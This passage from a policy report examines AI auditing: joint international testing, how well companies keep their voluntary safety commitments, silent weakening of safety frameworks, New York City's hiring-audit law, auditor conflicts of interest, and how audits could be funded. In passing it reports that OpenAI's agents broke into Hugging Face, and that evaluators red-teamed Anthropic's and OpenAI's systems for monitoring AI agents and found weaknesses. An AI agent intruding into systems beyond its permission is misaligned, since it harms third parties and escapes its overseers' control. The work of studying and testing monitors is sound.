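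Kenya's part in the joint tests suggests this concern is justified. In the multilingual test, Kenyan staff marked and analysed the Kiswahili answers. In the agent test, they also wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the lead institute ran those tasks and scored them with its own tools. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the tests. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

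Poverty is only part of the explanation, since Canada had no documented model runs either. The records don't show whether either country chose its role, but the result is a serious problem for mutual recognition. If Kenya accepted a foreign audit based on tests in English, Kenyans could be using a model whose safeguards nobody had properly checked in Kiswahili.

More chips would help, but only if local researchers decide what to test. Adan and colleagues also examined 12 African evaluation projects. One studied ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries and needed only a single consumer graphics card. Its African co-authors were credited only with collecting images, while others designed the study and analysed the results. By contrast, the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI used about 20 hours of processor time, paid for by a foundation grant, and kept control of its benchmark,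 data and publication.

Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test should have direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work and be free to publish. They also want several years of funding, because all 12 projects relied on resources that would run out. The network's richer members could grant access and the right to publish at little expense, but they would have to give up some control over the tests.

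## Do companies keep their promises and obey audit laws?

Every arrangement described so far, including international testing, depends on companies keeping their promises or obeying the law. Supporters of voluntary schemes assume that companies mostly keep their promises, and supporters of mandates assume that a law requiring audits will produce real ones. The September accord and the new state laws are too recent to test either assumption. Researchers have instead examined two sets of promises that AI companies made in 2023 and 2024, and a New York City law that has required audits of hiring software since July 2023.

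### The 2023 commitments to the White House

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, keeping the original wording. The promise to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, became three questions: whether the company stores the weights securely, whether it has a programme to detect insiders who might steal them, and whether it gives access only to staff who need it.

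Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on all 30 questions, and the whole team then settled the disagreements. A company got a point only if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the question asked. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%), and Apple came last with 13%. Average scores varied even more between the eight commitments than between companies.

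| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can and can't do | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Have staff and outsiders attack models to find weaknesses | 35% |
| Work on problems such as climate change and cancer | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

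The top score is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models, and most of those got full marks for having nothing to label. The other half averaged 84%, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment. Protecting model weights scored lowest, at either 17%, as in the paper's abstract, or 23%, as in its results. The figures differ because of Palantir. The text lists it among 11 companies that got no points for protecting weights, but the results table gives it full marks.

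A zero here means only that the team found no public evidence. A company that described its defences in detail would help thieves, and only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Some low scorers may therefore guard their models well. High scores can also mislead, because the team gave credit for any constructive step. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

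Vague wording made the scoring harder. For example, the companies had promised to keep "empowering trust and safety teams", and reasonable people can disagree about what that requires. The two scorers gave different answers to 117 of the 480 items, almost a quarter.

The scores also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. Every company described its model's capabilities, which it would have done anyway to attract customers. The companies that signed first averaged 69%, and those that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary practices were already closer to the commitments. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need to know what each company did beforehand, and the White House never asked for this.

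### The Seoul commitments

The promises companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 are easier to check. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework setting thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model whose risks it couldn't keep below them.

Most companies kept the simplest promise, which was to publish a framework. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A separate METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices, but METR doesn't count either among the twelve. *Frontier Safety Policies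 for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) is stricter and treats both as failures, so it counts eight of the 20 signatories as having failed, including all three Chinese ones.

Fewer companies kept the harder promise, to say when they would halt work on a model. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. A framework that combined the companies' best passages on each criterion would have scored 54%.

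These scores are low partly because the team chose a demanding benchmark for a young industry. They also cover only what companies wrote down, so a careful developer with a short framework would score badly. Scoring takes judgement, and all six researchers worked for SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. But the team published its reasoning for every score, so anyone can check whether a score was too generous.

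Establishing whether companies follow their frameworks is harder. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share test results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and limits. An earlier draft of the framework also set numerical thresholds for hacking ability. Grok 4 exceeded them, and xAI left them out of the final version, published in August 2025.

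Google's case is less clear. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing key safety information (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). A company spokesperson told TIME that it was fulfilling the commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested the model. Both sides could be right on the facts, because the lawmakers' complaint was about publication and the company's answer was about testing.

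#### Promises that change

A company can also stay in compliance with its framework by changing the framework. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of the Seoul frameworks commitment by commitment and checked each change against the company's own account of the revision. For the eight revisions that came with an account other than a full marked-up version, the companies' accounts did not reveal 64% of the material changes. The figure falls to 30% if mentioning the general area of a change counts as revealing it. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

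One of Google DeepMind's thresholds, for example, covered a model that sped up AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. The next version dropped the figure and the years and mentioned only "historical rates", while the announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened". An outsider could have checked for a doubling but would now have to argue about what counts as substantial.

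Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed them, or moved them to another document. If the 173 commitments that companies added also count as changes, that share falls to 48%. Companies were more open about improvements, failing to identify 52% of the strengthened commitments compared with 70% of the weakened ones. Zhu coded the changes with help from Claude models, and no other person coded them independently, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The DeepMind example doesn't depend on them, since anyone can compare the two texts.

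Auditors have more trouble with a company that weakens its promises than with one that breaks them. Suppose a company promises in January to have outsiders test every model, changes "will" to "may" in June, and uses no outside testers in July. An auditor who reads only the July framework would find that the company complied. The audit has to start from the version in force at the beginning of the audit period and list later changes.

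Nobody routinely checks whether companies keep their promises and obey audit laws. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outsiders have done little to assess whether companies comply with their own frameworks, and no standardised external audits exist. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six arrangements for governing AI and judges that companies' voluntary commitments have the weakest institutional design, although these commitments govern the most capable systems.

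### New York City's audit law

Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use software to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. Each year the employer must have an independent auditor compare how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the software. An employer that breaks these rules can be fined up to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not limit how much selection rates may differ between groups.

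In October and November 2023, a few months after the law took effect, 155 students at Cornell University looked for these documents as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. The sample was mainly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so other employers may have behaved differently. Public audits were still rare a year later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all they could find by November 2024, and the 44 reports covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

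#### Why an employer's silence means so little

The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human decision. The evidence therefore doesn't support the conclusion that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer that gives the software's score the most weight needs an audit, but another using identical software doesn't if it gives slightly more weight to an interview. The law firm Fisher Phillips explains that employers can properly say the law doesn't cover them as long as human managers play the main part in the decision.

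Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it, and doesn't have to report that decision. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the rules. It may also be looking for an auditor, have posted the audit where nobody can find it, or have hidden a bad result. Some of these explanations are lawful and others aren't, and an outsider can't tell which is true. The researchers call this "null compliance".

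Nobody knows how many employers the law covers, so the share that obey it is also unknown. Of the 267 employers in the study that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. This evidence fits a compliance rate of 100%, if only those 14 used software that the law covers, equally as well as a rate of about 10%, if half of the 267 did.

The published audits are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Only nine of their 386 comparisons between groups fell below the usual 80% rule of thumb, which might mean that the software is fair or that employers withheld worse results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below 80%, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. One employer took down a report that had shown ratios below 80% for two groups.

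Hiding a bad audit can be sensible for an employer. Publishing it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, and a large discrimination case could cost much more than the maximum fine for not publishing, which the researchers put at $547,500 a year. Legislators could remove most of the uncertainty by making every large employer file a short yearly statement of what hiring software it uses, how much weight it gives the results, and, if it has no audit, why it thinks it is exempt, so that officials know how many audits to expect.

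#### What the Comptroller found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by waiting for complaints. Applicants often don't know that software rejected them, so few know to complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, 75% never reached the department.

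The department had also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which might have spotted more problems. These are ordinary administrative failures, and the department agreed to correct most of them. It plans to train staff, route complaints properly and, where appropriate, interview employers and watch demonstrations of the software.

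New Yorkers learned of these failures only because a separate public body reviewed the enforcement. Such reviews are uncommon. The Ada Lovelace Institute found in May 2026 that governments do little to measure whether oversight works, and the UN's scientific panel concluded much the same about AI governance generally. A government that counted published audits but never had a sample of them repeated would have missed almost everything the Comptroller found.

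### When a broken promise breaks the law

A company's promise can have legal force even if no AI law required the company to make it. American consumer protection law prohibits businesses from deceiving their customers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general enforce it. Officials can treat a false statement as deceptive if it is likely to influence customers, such as a developer's claim on its website that an outside laboratory tests every new model before release. The FTC usually seeks an order against the company first, and can seek fines if the company breaks the order.

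Unlike researchers such as Wang and colleagues, officials can also demand evidence that a company hasn't published. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that people at other AI companies received similar demands, and that the FTC is relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices.

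Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general followed on 14 October. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports their central allegation that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". If the states win, a general assurance of safety could make a developer liable, even if it never promised a particular test.

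Consumer law is still not a complete substitute for an AI law. It mainly protects people who use a product, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the break-in did not result from anything Hugging Face had bought from OpenAI. A company can also openly withdraw a promise and stop following it, and officials choose which companies to pursue. The FTC's chairman helps lead the task force that oversees the September accord, so the companies' main negotiating partner has some power to punish them for what they publish.

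#### Does this make companies promise less?

A company's lawyers have reason to prefer "we take safety seriously" to "we test every model for thirty days before release", because a court can easily establish whether the company tested for thirty days. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a company to lawsuits, but consider this part of the accountability that frameworks should provide. Even if this is fair, companies still have an incentive to be vague.

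There are signs that promises are getting vaguer. xAI wrote in its February 2025 framework that it "would" take various steps, including immediately notifying the police of certain threats, but changed "would" to "may" in the August version. Companies have other reasons to loosen promises, though, such as competition or finding that a threshold made little sense, and these changes came well before the FTC's investigation.

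Zhu's figures allow a rough test of whether the threat of fines leads companies to weaken their commitments. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it. In the three revisions before that date for which companies published an account, 78% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72% in the five revisions after it. These figures don't support the idea that legal liability has made companies retreat further, but eight revisions are too few to rule out an effect, and companies may have weakened their commitments while the bill was still under discussion.

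SB 53 also limits how far a company can back away from its promises, because a large developer must have a framework that describes its thresholds, but the law doesn't require those thresholds to be precise. Legislators who want specific promises would have to require details such as a number, a test and a date for each threshold. A company then couldn't reduce its legal risk by saying less, and its careful rivals wouldn't be the only ones exposed to lawsuits.

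SB 53 requires companies to explain material changes to their frameworks within 30 days, but the requirement hasn't clearly made revisions easier to follow. The share of changes that companies failed to identify was 60% before the law took effect and 67% afterwards. A company can comply by explaining in general terms why it revised its framework. Zhu recommends requiring a list of every material change and its direction. This would take developers very little work, since their staff presumably know what they changed, and Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of most of its revisions.

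### The accord and the state laws

Five of the six companies that signed the September accord, all but xAI, had also made the 2023 commitments. By the end of 2024, all five had published evidence that outsiders had tested their models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that the tests covered every danger on the White House's list. Given this record, the signatories will probably announce their auditors on time but differ in what they let the auditors examine. The scores on the 2023 commitments can't predict how good the audits will be, because they measured only whether companies had published evidence that they had taken a step.

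The accord's promise of an internal team to check the controls may require more change. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks on internal audits, and none of the six signatories got above 25%. OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia got zero. All twelve companies in the study scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators report without interference. Companies may do more than they write down, but customers have no way to know. The roadmaps due by 31 December would be a good place to state that the auditor, not the company, decides what the audit report says.

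Illinois avoided the worst flaw in New York's law by basing its audit duty on a company's revenue and the computing power it used for training, instead of on how much weight managers give a piece of software. The state also has only a handful of companies to watch, and each must publish a summary of its audit. If OpenAI posted no summary in 2028, few people would doubt that the law applied to it. There could still be doubt about a company near the threshold, because the amount of computing used to train a model isn't always public.

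The Comptroller's findings are a more serious warning for Illinois. New York officials read 32 published audits and missed most of the potential problems, and Illinois officials will also have to work from redacted reports. An Illinois audit will also reveal little about a company that loosened its framework shortly beforehand, unless the auditor compares the versions. But New York's experience is with employers that use hiring tools, and many of those employers are little known. Frontier developers attract far more attention from journalists and researchers, which could make them more careful.

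California's law will be harder to judge from outside because developers are allowed to operate without an audit. If few of them hire a recognised auditor, the scheme could be unattractive, or they could be using other auditors or not want an audit. The state could find out by asking each large developer to explain its choice every year, much as New York could ask employers. Otherwise, in 2028 officials may have a register of competent auditors but no reliable way to tell whether the companies that most need an audit are using them.

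## Who pays, and can a paid auditor be independent?

A developer that uses a recognised auditor can still choose one that is unlikely to embarrass it. The September accord and the Illinois law both allow an auditee-pays model, in which the company picks its auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. The auditor then has a financial reason to overlook problems, though it could lose its reputation and accreditation if anyone found out.

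### When leniency pays

A simple model compares the two. Let p be the extra chance that a critical report costs the auditor its client, V the future profit from that client, d the chance that someone catches a lenient auditor, and F what the auditor would then lose. The auditor gains from leniency if:

p × V > d × F

Suppose an auditor has three clients, each worth $3 million in future profit, and a critical report raises the chance of losing one of them by 40 percentage points (all the numbers are illustrative). Writing that report costs the auditor $1.2 million on average. If a supervisor catches the auditor being lenient, the auditor loses its accreditation and all three clients, worth $9 million, and pays a $1 million fine. If the supervisor catches 5% of lenient auditors, the average penalty is $500,000, so leniency leaves the auditor $700,000 better off. The supervisor would have to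 catch more than 12% of lenient auditors to make honesty more profitable.

An auditor with a single client would face a penalty of $4 million instead of $10 million, so the supervisor would have to catch more than 30% of lenient auditors to deter leniency. In a market with about five frontier developers, many auditors could have only one client.

Now suppose a neutral body assigns and pays the auditors. The company can't dismiss its auditor, and next year's assignments don't depend on this year's findings. The company might still complain to the neutral body, so assume a critical report raises the chance of losing the work by 2 percentage points. Reporting honestly now costs the auditor $60,000 on average, far less than the average penalty of $500,000.

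An auditor on a fixed fee can still save money by doing less work. If skipping half the tests saves $600,000, a careless but favourable report is worth $660,000 to the auditor, so leniency is profitable again. The neutral body therefore also has to check the audits and catch at least about 7% of the careless ones.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on these incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many of its more polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the plant hires and pays. Auditors had to renew their certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000.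 Many auditors probably didn't take all the readings they reported, and the state's pollution regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something different. Their two-year trial covered all 473 plants that needed such an audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants at random for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

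- **Assignment:** the researchers gave each plant an auditor at random.
- **Pay:** auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- **Repeat checks:** engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy bonus:** in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000, and the rest 40,000.

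Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Under those rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

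About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules had also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties, such as disconnecting a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. Plants could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated its readings, and repeat checks would do less if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win work. The old rules already included certification and rotation, and neither had prevented false reports. Under both the old and new rules, about three plants in ten submitted no audit, so the better incentives didn't solve the problem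 of companies avoiding audits.

The same reform would be harder in AI auditing. Two competent technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar results, but two AI institutes can score the same answers differently, so a neutral body might not be able to tell whether a disagreement is due to leniency. The Gujarat trial had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, but with only three firms able to audit a frontier developer, a company could get to know all of them and stay on good terms with each.

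Repeat checks would also be less frequent and more expensive. If a neutral body repeated 20% of six yearly audits, it would repeat about one a year. An auditor that examined one developer each year would have a 33% chance of going five years without having an audit repeated. Each repeat of a moderate-assurance (AAL-2) audit would cost at least $1 million and take months, during which the model might change. Repeating a few important tests within days would be much closer to what the colleges did.

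Finally, the plants cut pollution because they feared a regulator that could close them. A more truthful audit of an AI company may change little if the company can release its model anyway.

### Credit ratings and company accounts

Many credit-rating agencies charge the borrowers whose debt they rate. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that found signs of bias. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex bundles of loans more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and that the gap predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency that charges borrowers with one that charges investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first probably had more business at stake, as the model above would predict.

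An AI auditor may depend more on each client than a rating agency with thousands of borrowers does. Its leniency may also be harder to detect. Anyone can eventually compare credit ratings with how many borrowers defaulted, but the catastrophes that AI auditors are supposed to help prevent are rare, so a lenient auditor might look competent for years.

In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with rating agencies that required borrowers to pay upfront, so a borrower could no longer withhold the fee after a poor rating. Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the audit result has a similar effect. Under both rules, the rating agency or auditor still has a reason to please the client, because it wants to be hired again.

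Congress went further with accountants. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing the company (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted such consulting and created the PCAOB to supervise auditors. According to the PCAOB's *In the Arena*, a congressional report had recommended a similar body in the 1970s, after the railway company Penn Central went bankrupt. Congress did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, supported the idea. Companies also continued to pay their own auditors.

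The PCAOB has found many poor audits. Senators Warren and Whitehouse complained in a letter that its inspectors had found deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined in one year, across more than 200 firms. Among the four largest firms, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. A serious deficiency means the auditor didn't have enough evidence for its opinion, though the company's accounts may still have been correct.

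CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds of a fall as large as the latest one happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. The earlier trend would have given a rate of 14% to 17%. Meanwhile, the SEC under President Trump had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The auditors may have improved greatly in a year, or the board or the SEC may have removed findings that inspectors had proposed. Outsiders can't tell what caused the fall because the law keeps most of the inspection process secret.

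Supervision can still work without a change in who pays, because a credible inspector raises both d and F. But an AI supervisor would be open to the same political pressure, and outsiders would have much less data to detect it with. The PCAOB inspected about 64 audits at each of the four largest firms. If six developers each had one audit a year, a fall in the rate of serious deficiencies from 20% to 8% would reduce the expected number of deficient audits from about one a year to about half, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

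### What evaluation costs and who pays now

Most organisations that assess AI models are funded by a mixture of donations and payments from AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. Little is publicly known about what individual audits cost, because contracts often restrict what evaluators may disclose. Brundage and colleagues' rough cost estimates for each assurance level are still the best general figures.

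Narrow checks can be much cheaper. METR's *Updates* describe a March 2026 check in which a single employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another research group, reported a similar exercise at OpenAI. At the British AI Security Institute's average cost of $354,000 per person per year, three weeks of one person's time costs about $20,000. This excludes preparation, which can take much longer than the test.

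Running a whole research programme is more expensive. METR sought about $5 million for each of its three main areas of work in 2026, according to its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025): measuring what models can do, assessing risks, and studying how well developers monitor their models. Evaluators also have to protect the secrets that companies show them. Attackers stole a key to public AI models from METR in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they didn't reach any sensitive information.

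Philanthropy pays for most of this work. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $38 million in funding for a joint project with the research institute RAND, including about $17 million for METR. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised commitments of about $71 million, not far below the AI Security Institute's original budget for the year, though donors may spread the payments over several years. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, lists in *Funders* a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large American grant-maker.

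These sums weaken Koivula and Tlaie's 2025 claim that philanthropy can't support enough independent assessment. Their other objection, that philanthropy is unpredictable, still holds. A donor can stop giving for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work, and an evaluator with less publicity than METR may find it hard to raise any money.

METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies, and it bans donations from employees of frontier developers. But it does use a lot of free access to their models, which ordinary customers would pay for. Losing that access could be as damaging as losing a fee. The EU's code of practice reduces this danger. Developers that follow it must give outside evaluators free access to models that could pose systemic risks, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

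Developers also pay for evaluations directly. In 2024 Anthropic began funding outsiders to develop new ones, as The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools* reports. Such grants can produce useful tests, but they give the developer influence over which dangers outsiders study.

### Six ways to pay

The source of the money matters less than who chooses the auditor and what that person wants to hear.

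| Source | Who chooses the auditor | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company fees | The company | Money is available immediately | The auditor needs to please the company |
| Pooled levy | The managers of the fund | No company can reward or punish its own auditor | Large contributors may influence the managers |
| Public grants | A government agency | They can fund work that no company would buy | Ministers can cut the money or apply pressure |
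| Philanthropy | Evaluators and their donors | Evaluators need no paying clients | Donors may stop, or share a single outlook |
| Insurers | The insurer | The insurer loses money if the auditor misses a fault | Policies cover only part of a catastrophe |
| Public procurement | The supplier, unless the government insists on choosing | It creates demand without a new law | The supplier usually still pays |

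Insurers want to know the true risk, which is why Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, although they don't recommend any payment model yet. But an insurer would buy much less auditing than society needs, because it cares only about losses it would have to pay. Suppose an audit lowers the yearly chance of a $5 billion accident from 2% to 1%, and the developer's policy pays out at most $100 million. The audit saves the insurer an average of $1 million a year, about the cost of one AAL-2 audit, while preventing an average of $50 million a year in losses to society as a whole.

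Insurers may also refuse to cover AI at all, because one faulty model could harm customers around the world at once. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want strong liability laws as well as insurance. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require frontier companies that sell to the state to carry insurance that explicitly covers those risks.

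Procurement mainly creates demand for audits. A health or defence ministry could refuse to buy a model without a recent audit, and could name the auditor itself. If the developer chose the auditor, the old conflict of interest would remain. Partnership on AI recommends that governments review their purchasing and funding rules to support outside assessment. Procurement has no effect on a model that a company keeps for its own staff.

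Public grants suit work that all auditors need but none can easily sell, such as training new specialists or building shared tests. *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem*, by the American government agency NTIA, records concerns that companies could capture the auditors they hire. The agency favours more federal support for independent auditing, including research money, data and computing power, and wants the government to be able to carry out evaluations itself as a backstop.

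Someone also has to pay for supervising the auditors. An earlier version of California's law on registering AI auditors would have charged them a fee to cover the state's reasonable costs, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. If 20 auditors shared the state's estimated cost of $5 million to $10 million a year, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000, which could exclude the small specialists the market needs most.

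### The clearinghouse proposal

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would stand between developers and their auditors. The federation is an American policy organisation, and its September memo, by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, makes four recommendations:

1. **Oversight:** Congress creates the clearinghouse and gives the government direct oversight of AI auditing firms.
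2. **Accreditation:** auditors have to meet clear minimum standards before they can take part.
3. **Funding:** developers that opt in pay fees, which finance the accredited auditors and help new firms enter the market.
4. **Assignment:** the clearinghouse decides which auditor examines which developer.

Garcia and Siegel Singh compare this to car safety, where buyers rely on independent crash tests rather than the manufacturer's opinion. They chose private auditors partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. In their view, an agency that did all the testing would be too exposed to party politics, but one that supervised private experts could still do useful work.

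The proposal addresses the most important part of the conflict of interest, because a developer could no longer dismiss an auditor to get a better report. Auditors would risk losing their accreditation, and new firms would make it easier to remove a bad one. The Gujarat trial suggests that the clearinghouse should also pay enough for a thorough audit and have a second auditor repeat some of the work.

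Voluntary membership is the weak point. A developer that expects a bad audit could stay out, and one that gets a bad audit could leave and stop paying fees. The auditor would be fairly safe, but the clearinghouse would have a reason to keep its members happy, perhaps by assigning them more lenient auditors. Congress could prevent this by requiring members to commit for several years and pay in advance. Federal agencies could also buy only from members, so a developer that left would lose its federal sales.

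The clearinghouse would be no more protected from politics than the rest of the government. The changes at the PCAOB show how quickly an administration can replace a supervisor's leaders and cut its budget. Separate fee income would help only if officials couldn't reduce or redirect it.

Other proposals leave companies with more choice. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea, proposes that the government set safety standards and license competing verifiers. Companies could opt in to gain a trusted label and more legal certainty. Competition could make verifiers faster and cheaper, but if companies pick their own verifiers, the verifiers may also compete to be lenient.

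Anthropic (2026) calls this danger "evaluator shopping" in its Advanced AI Framework. The company suggests that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the quality of their reasoning, then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. It also suggests funding evaluations with government money or a common industry fund. These are options, though. The framework requires only that a developer engage an evaluator with no financial interest in it and no major conflicts of interest. It doesn't make clear whether a large yearly fee would count as a financial interest.

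### A sample levy on six developers

A compulsory levy would remove the option to leave. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that leading developers each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A company that spends $19 billion to $100 billion would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, partly to reduce the antitrust problems that arise when competitors pool money.

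The following budget illustrates what six developers might need. It uses the cost estimates from Brundage and colleagues and assumes four major releases per developer each year.

| Yearly cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Six company-wide audits at $2 million each | $12.0 million |
| 24 basic audits of new models at $450,000 each | $10.8 million |
| Repeating a fifth of that work with a second auditor | $4.6 million |
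| Staff of the fund and a reserve | $2.6 million |
| Total | $30.0 million |

If the six developers together spend $300 billion a year on AI, a levy of 0.01% of that spending would raise the whole budget. This is a fifth of the rate that Koivula and Tlaie suggest.

| Developer | AI spending (invented) | Levy at 0.01% | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 billion | $10.0 million | $5 million |
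| B | $80 billion | $8.0 million | $5 million |
| C | $60 billion | $6.0 million | $5 million |
| D | $40 billion | $4.0 million | $5 million |
| E | $15 billion | $1.5 million | $5 million |
| F | $5 billion | $0.5 million | $5 million |

A levy based on spending is easier on small developers than an equal share, which would cost developer F 0.1% of its spending, twenty times developer A's rate. But an audit of F may cost nearly as much as an audit of A, so under a spending-based levy A would pay for much of the work on its competitors. A would also provide a third of the fund's income.

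If the levy were voluntary and A left, the fund would save a sixth of its costs but lose a third of its income, and the others' rate would have to rise by 25%. A could threaten to leave in order to influence the fund's managers. If A can't leave and has no vote on assignments, its large share of the funding gives it much less power.

Raising the money would be easier than finding enough auditors. Even at the higher rate, which would raise $150 million, the levy would be a tiny part of what developers spend. But Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside assessment of frontier AI, including those at government institutes. If the fund suddenly offered $150 million, auditors might raise their prices or take on more work than they could do well. Starting with a small levy and using part of the income to train auditors would probably achieve more.

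### Pressure without a fee

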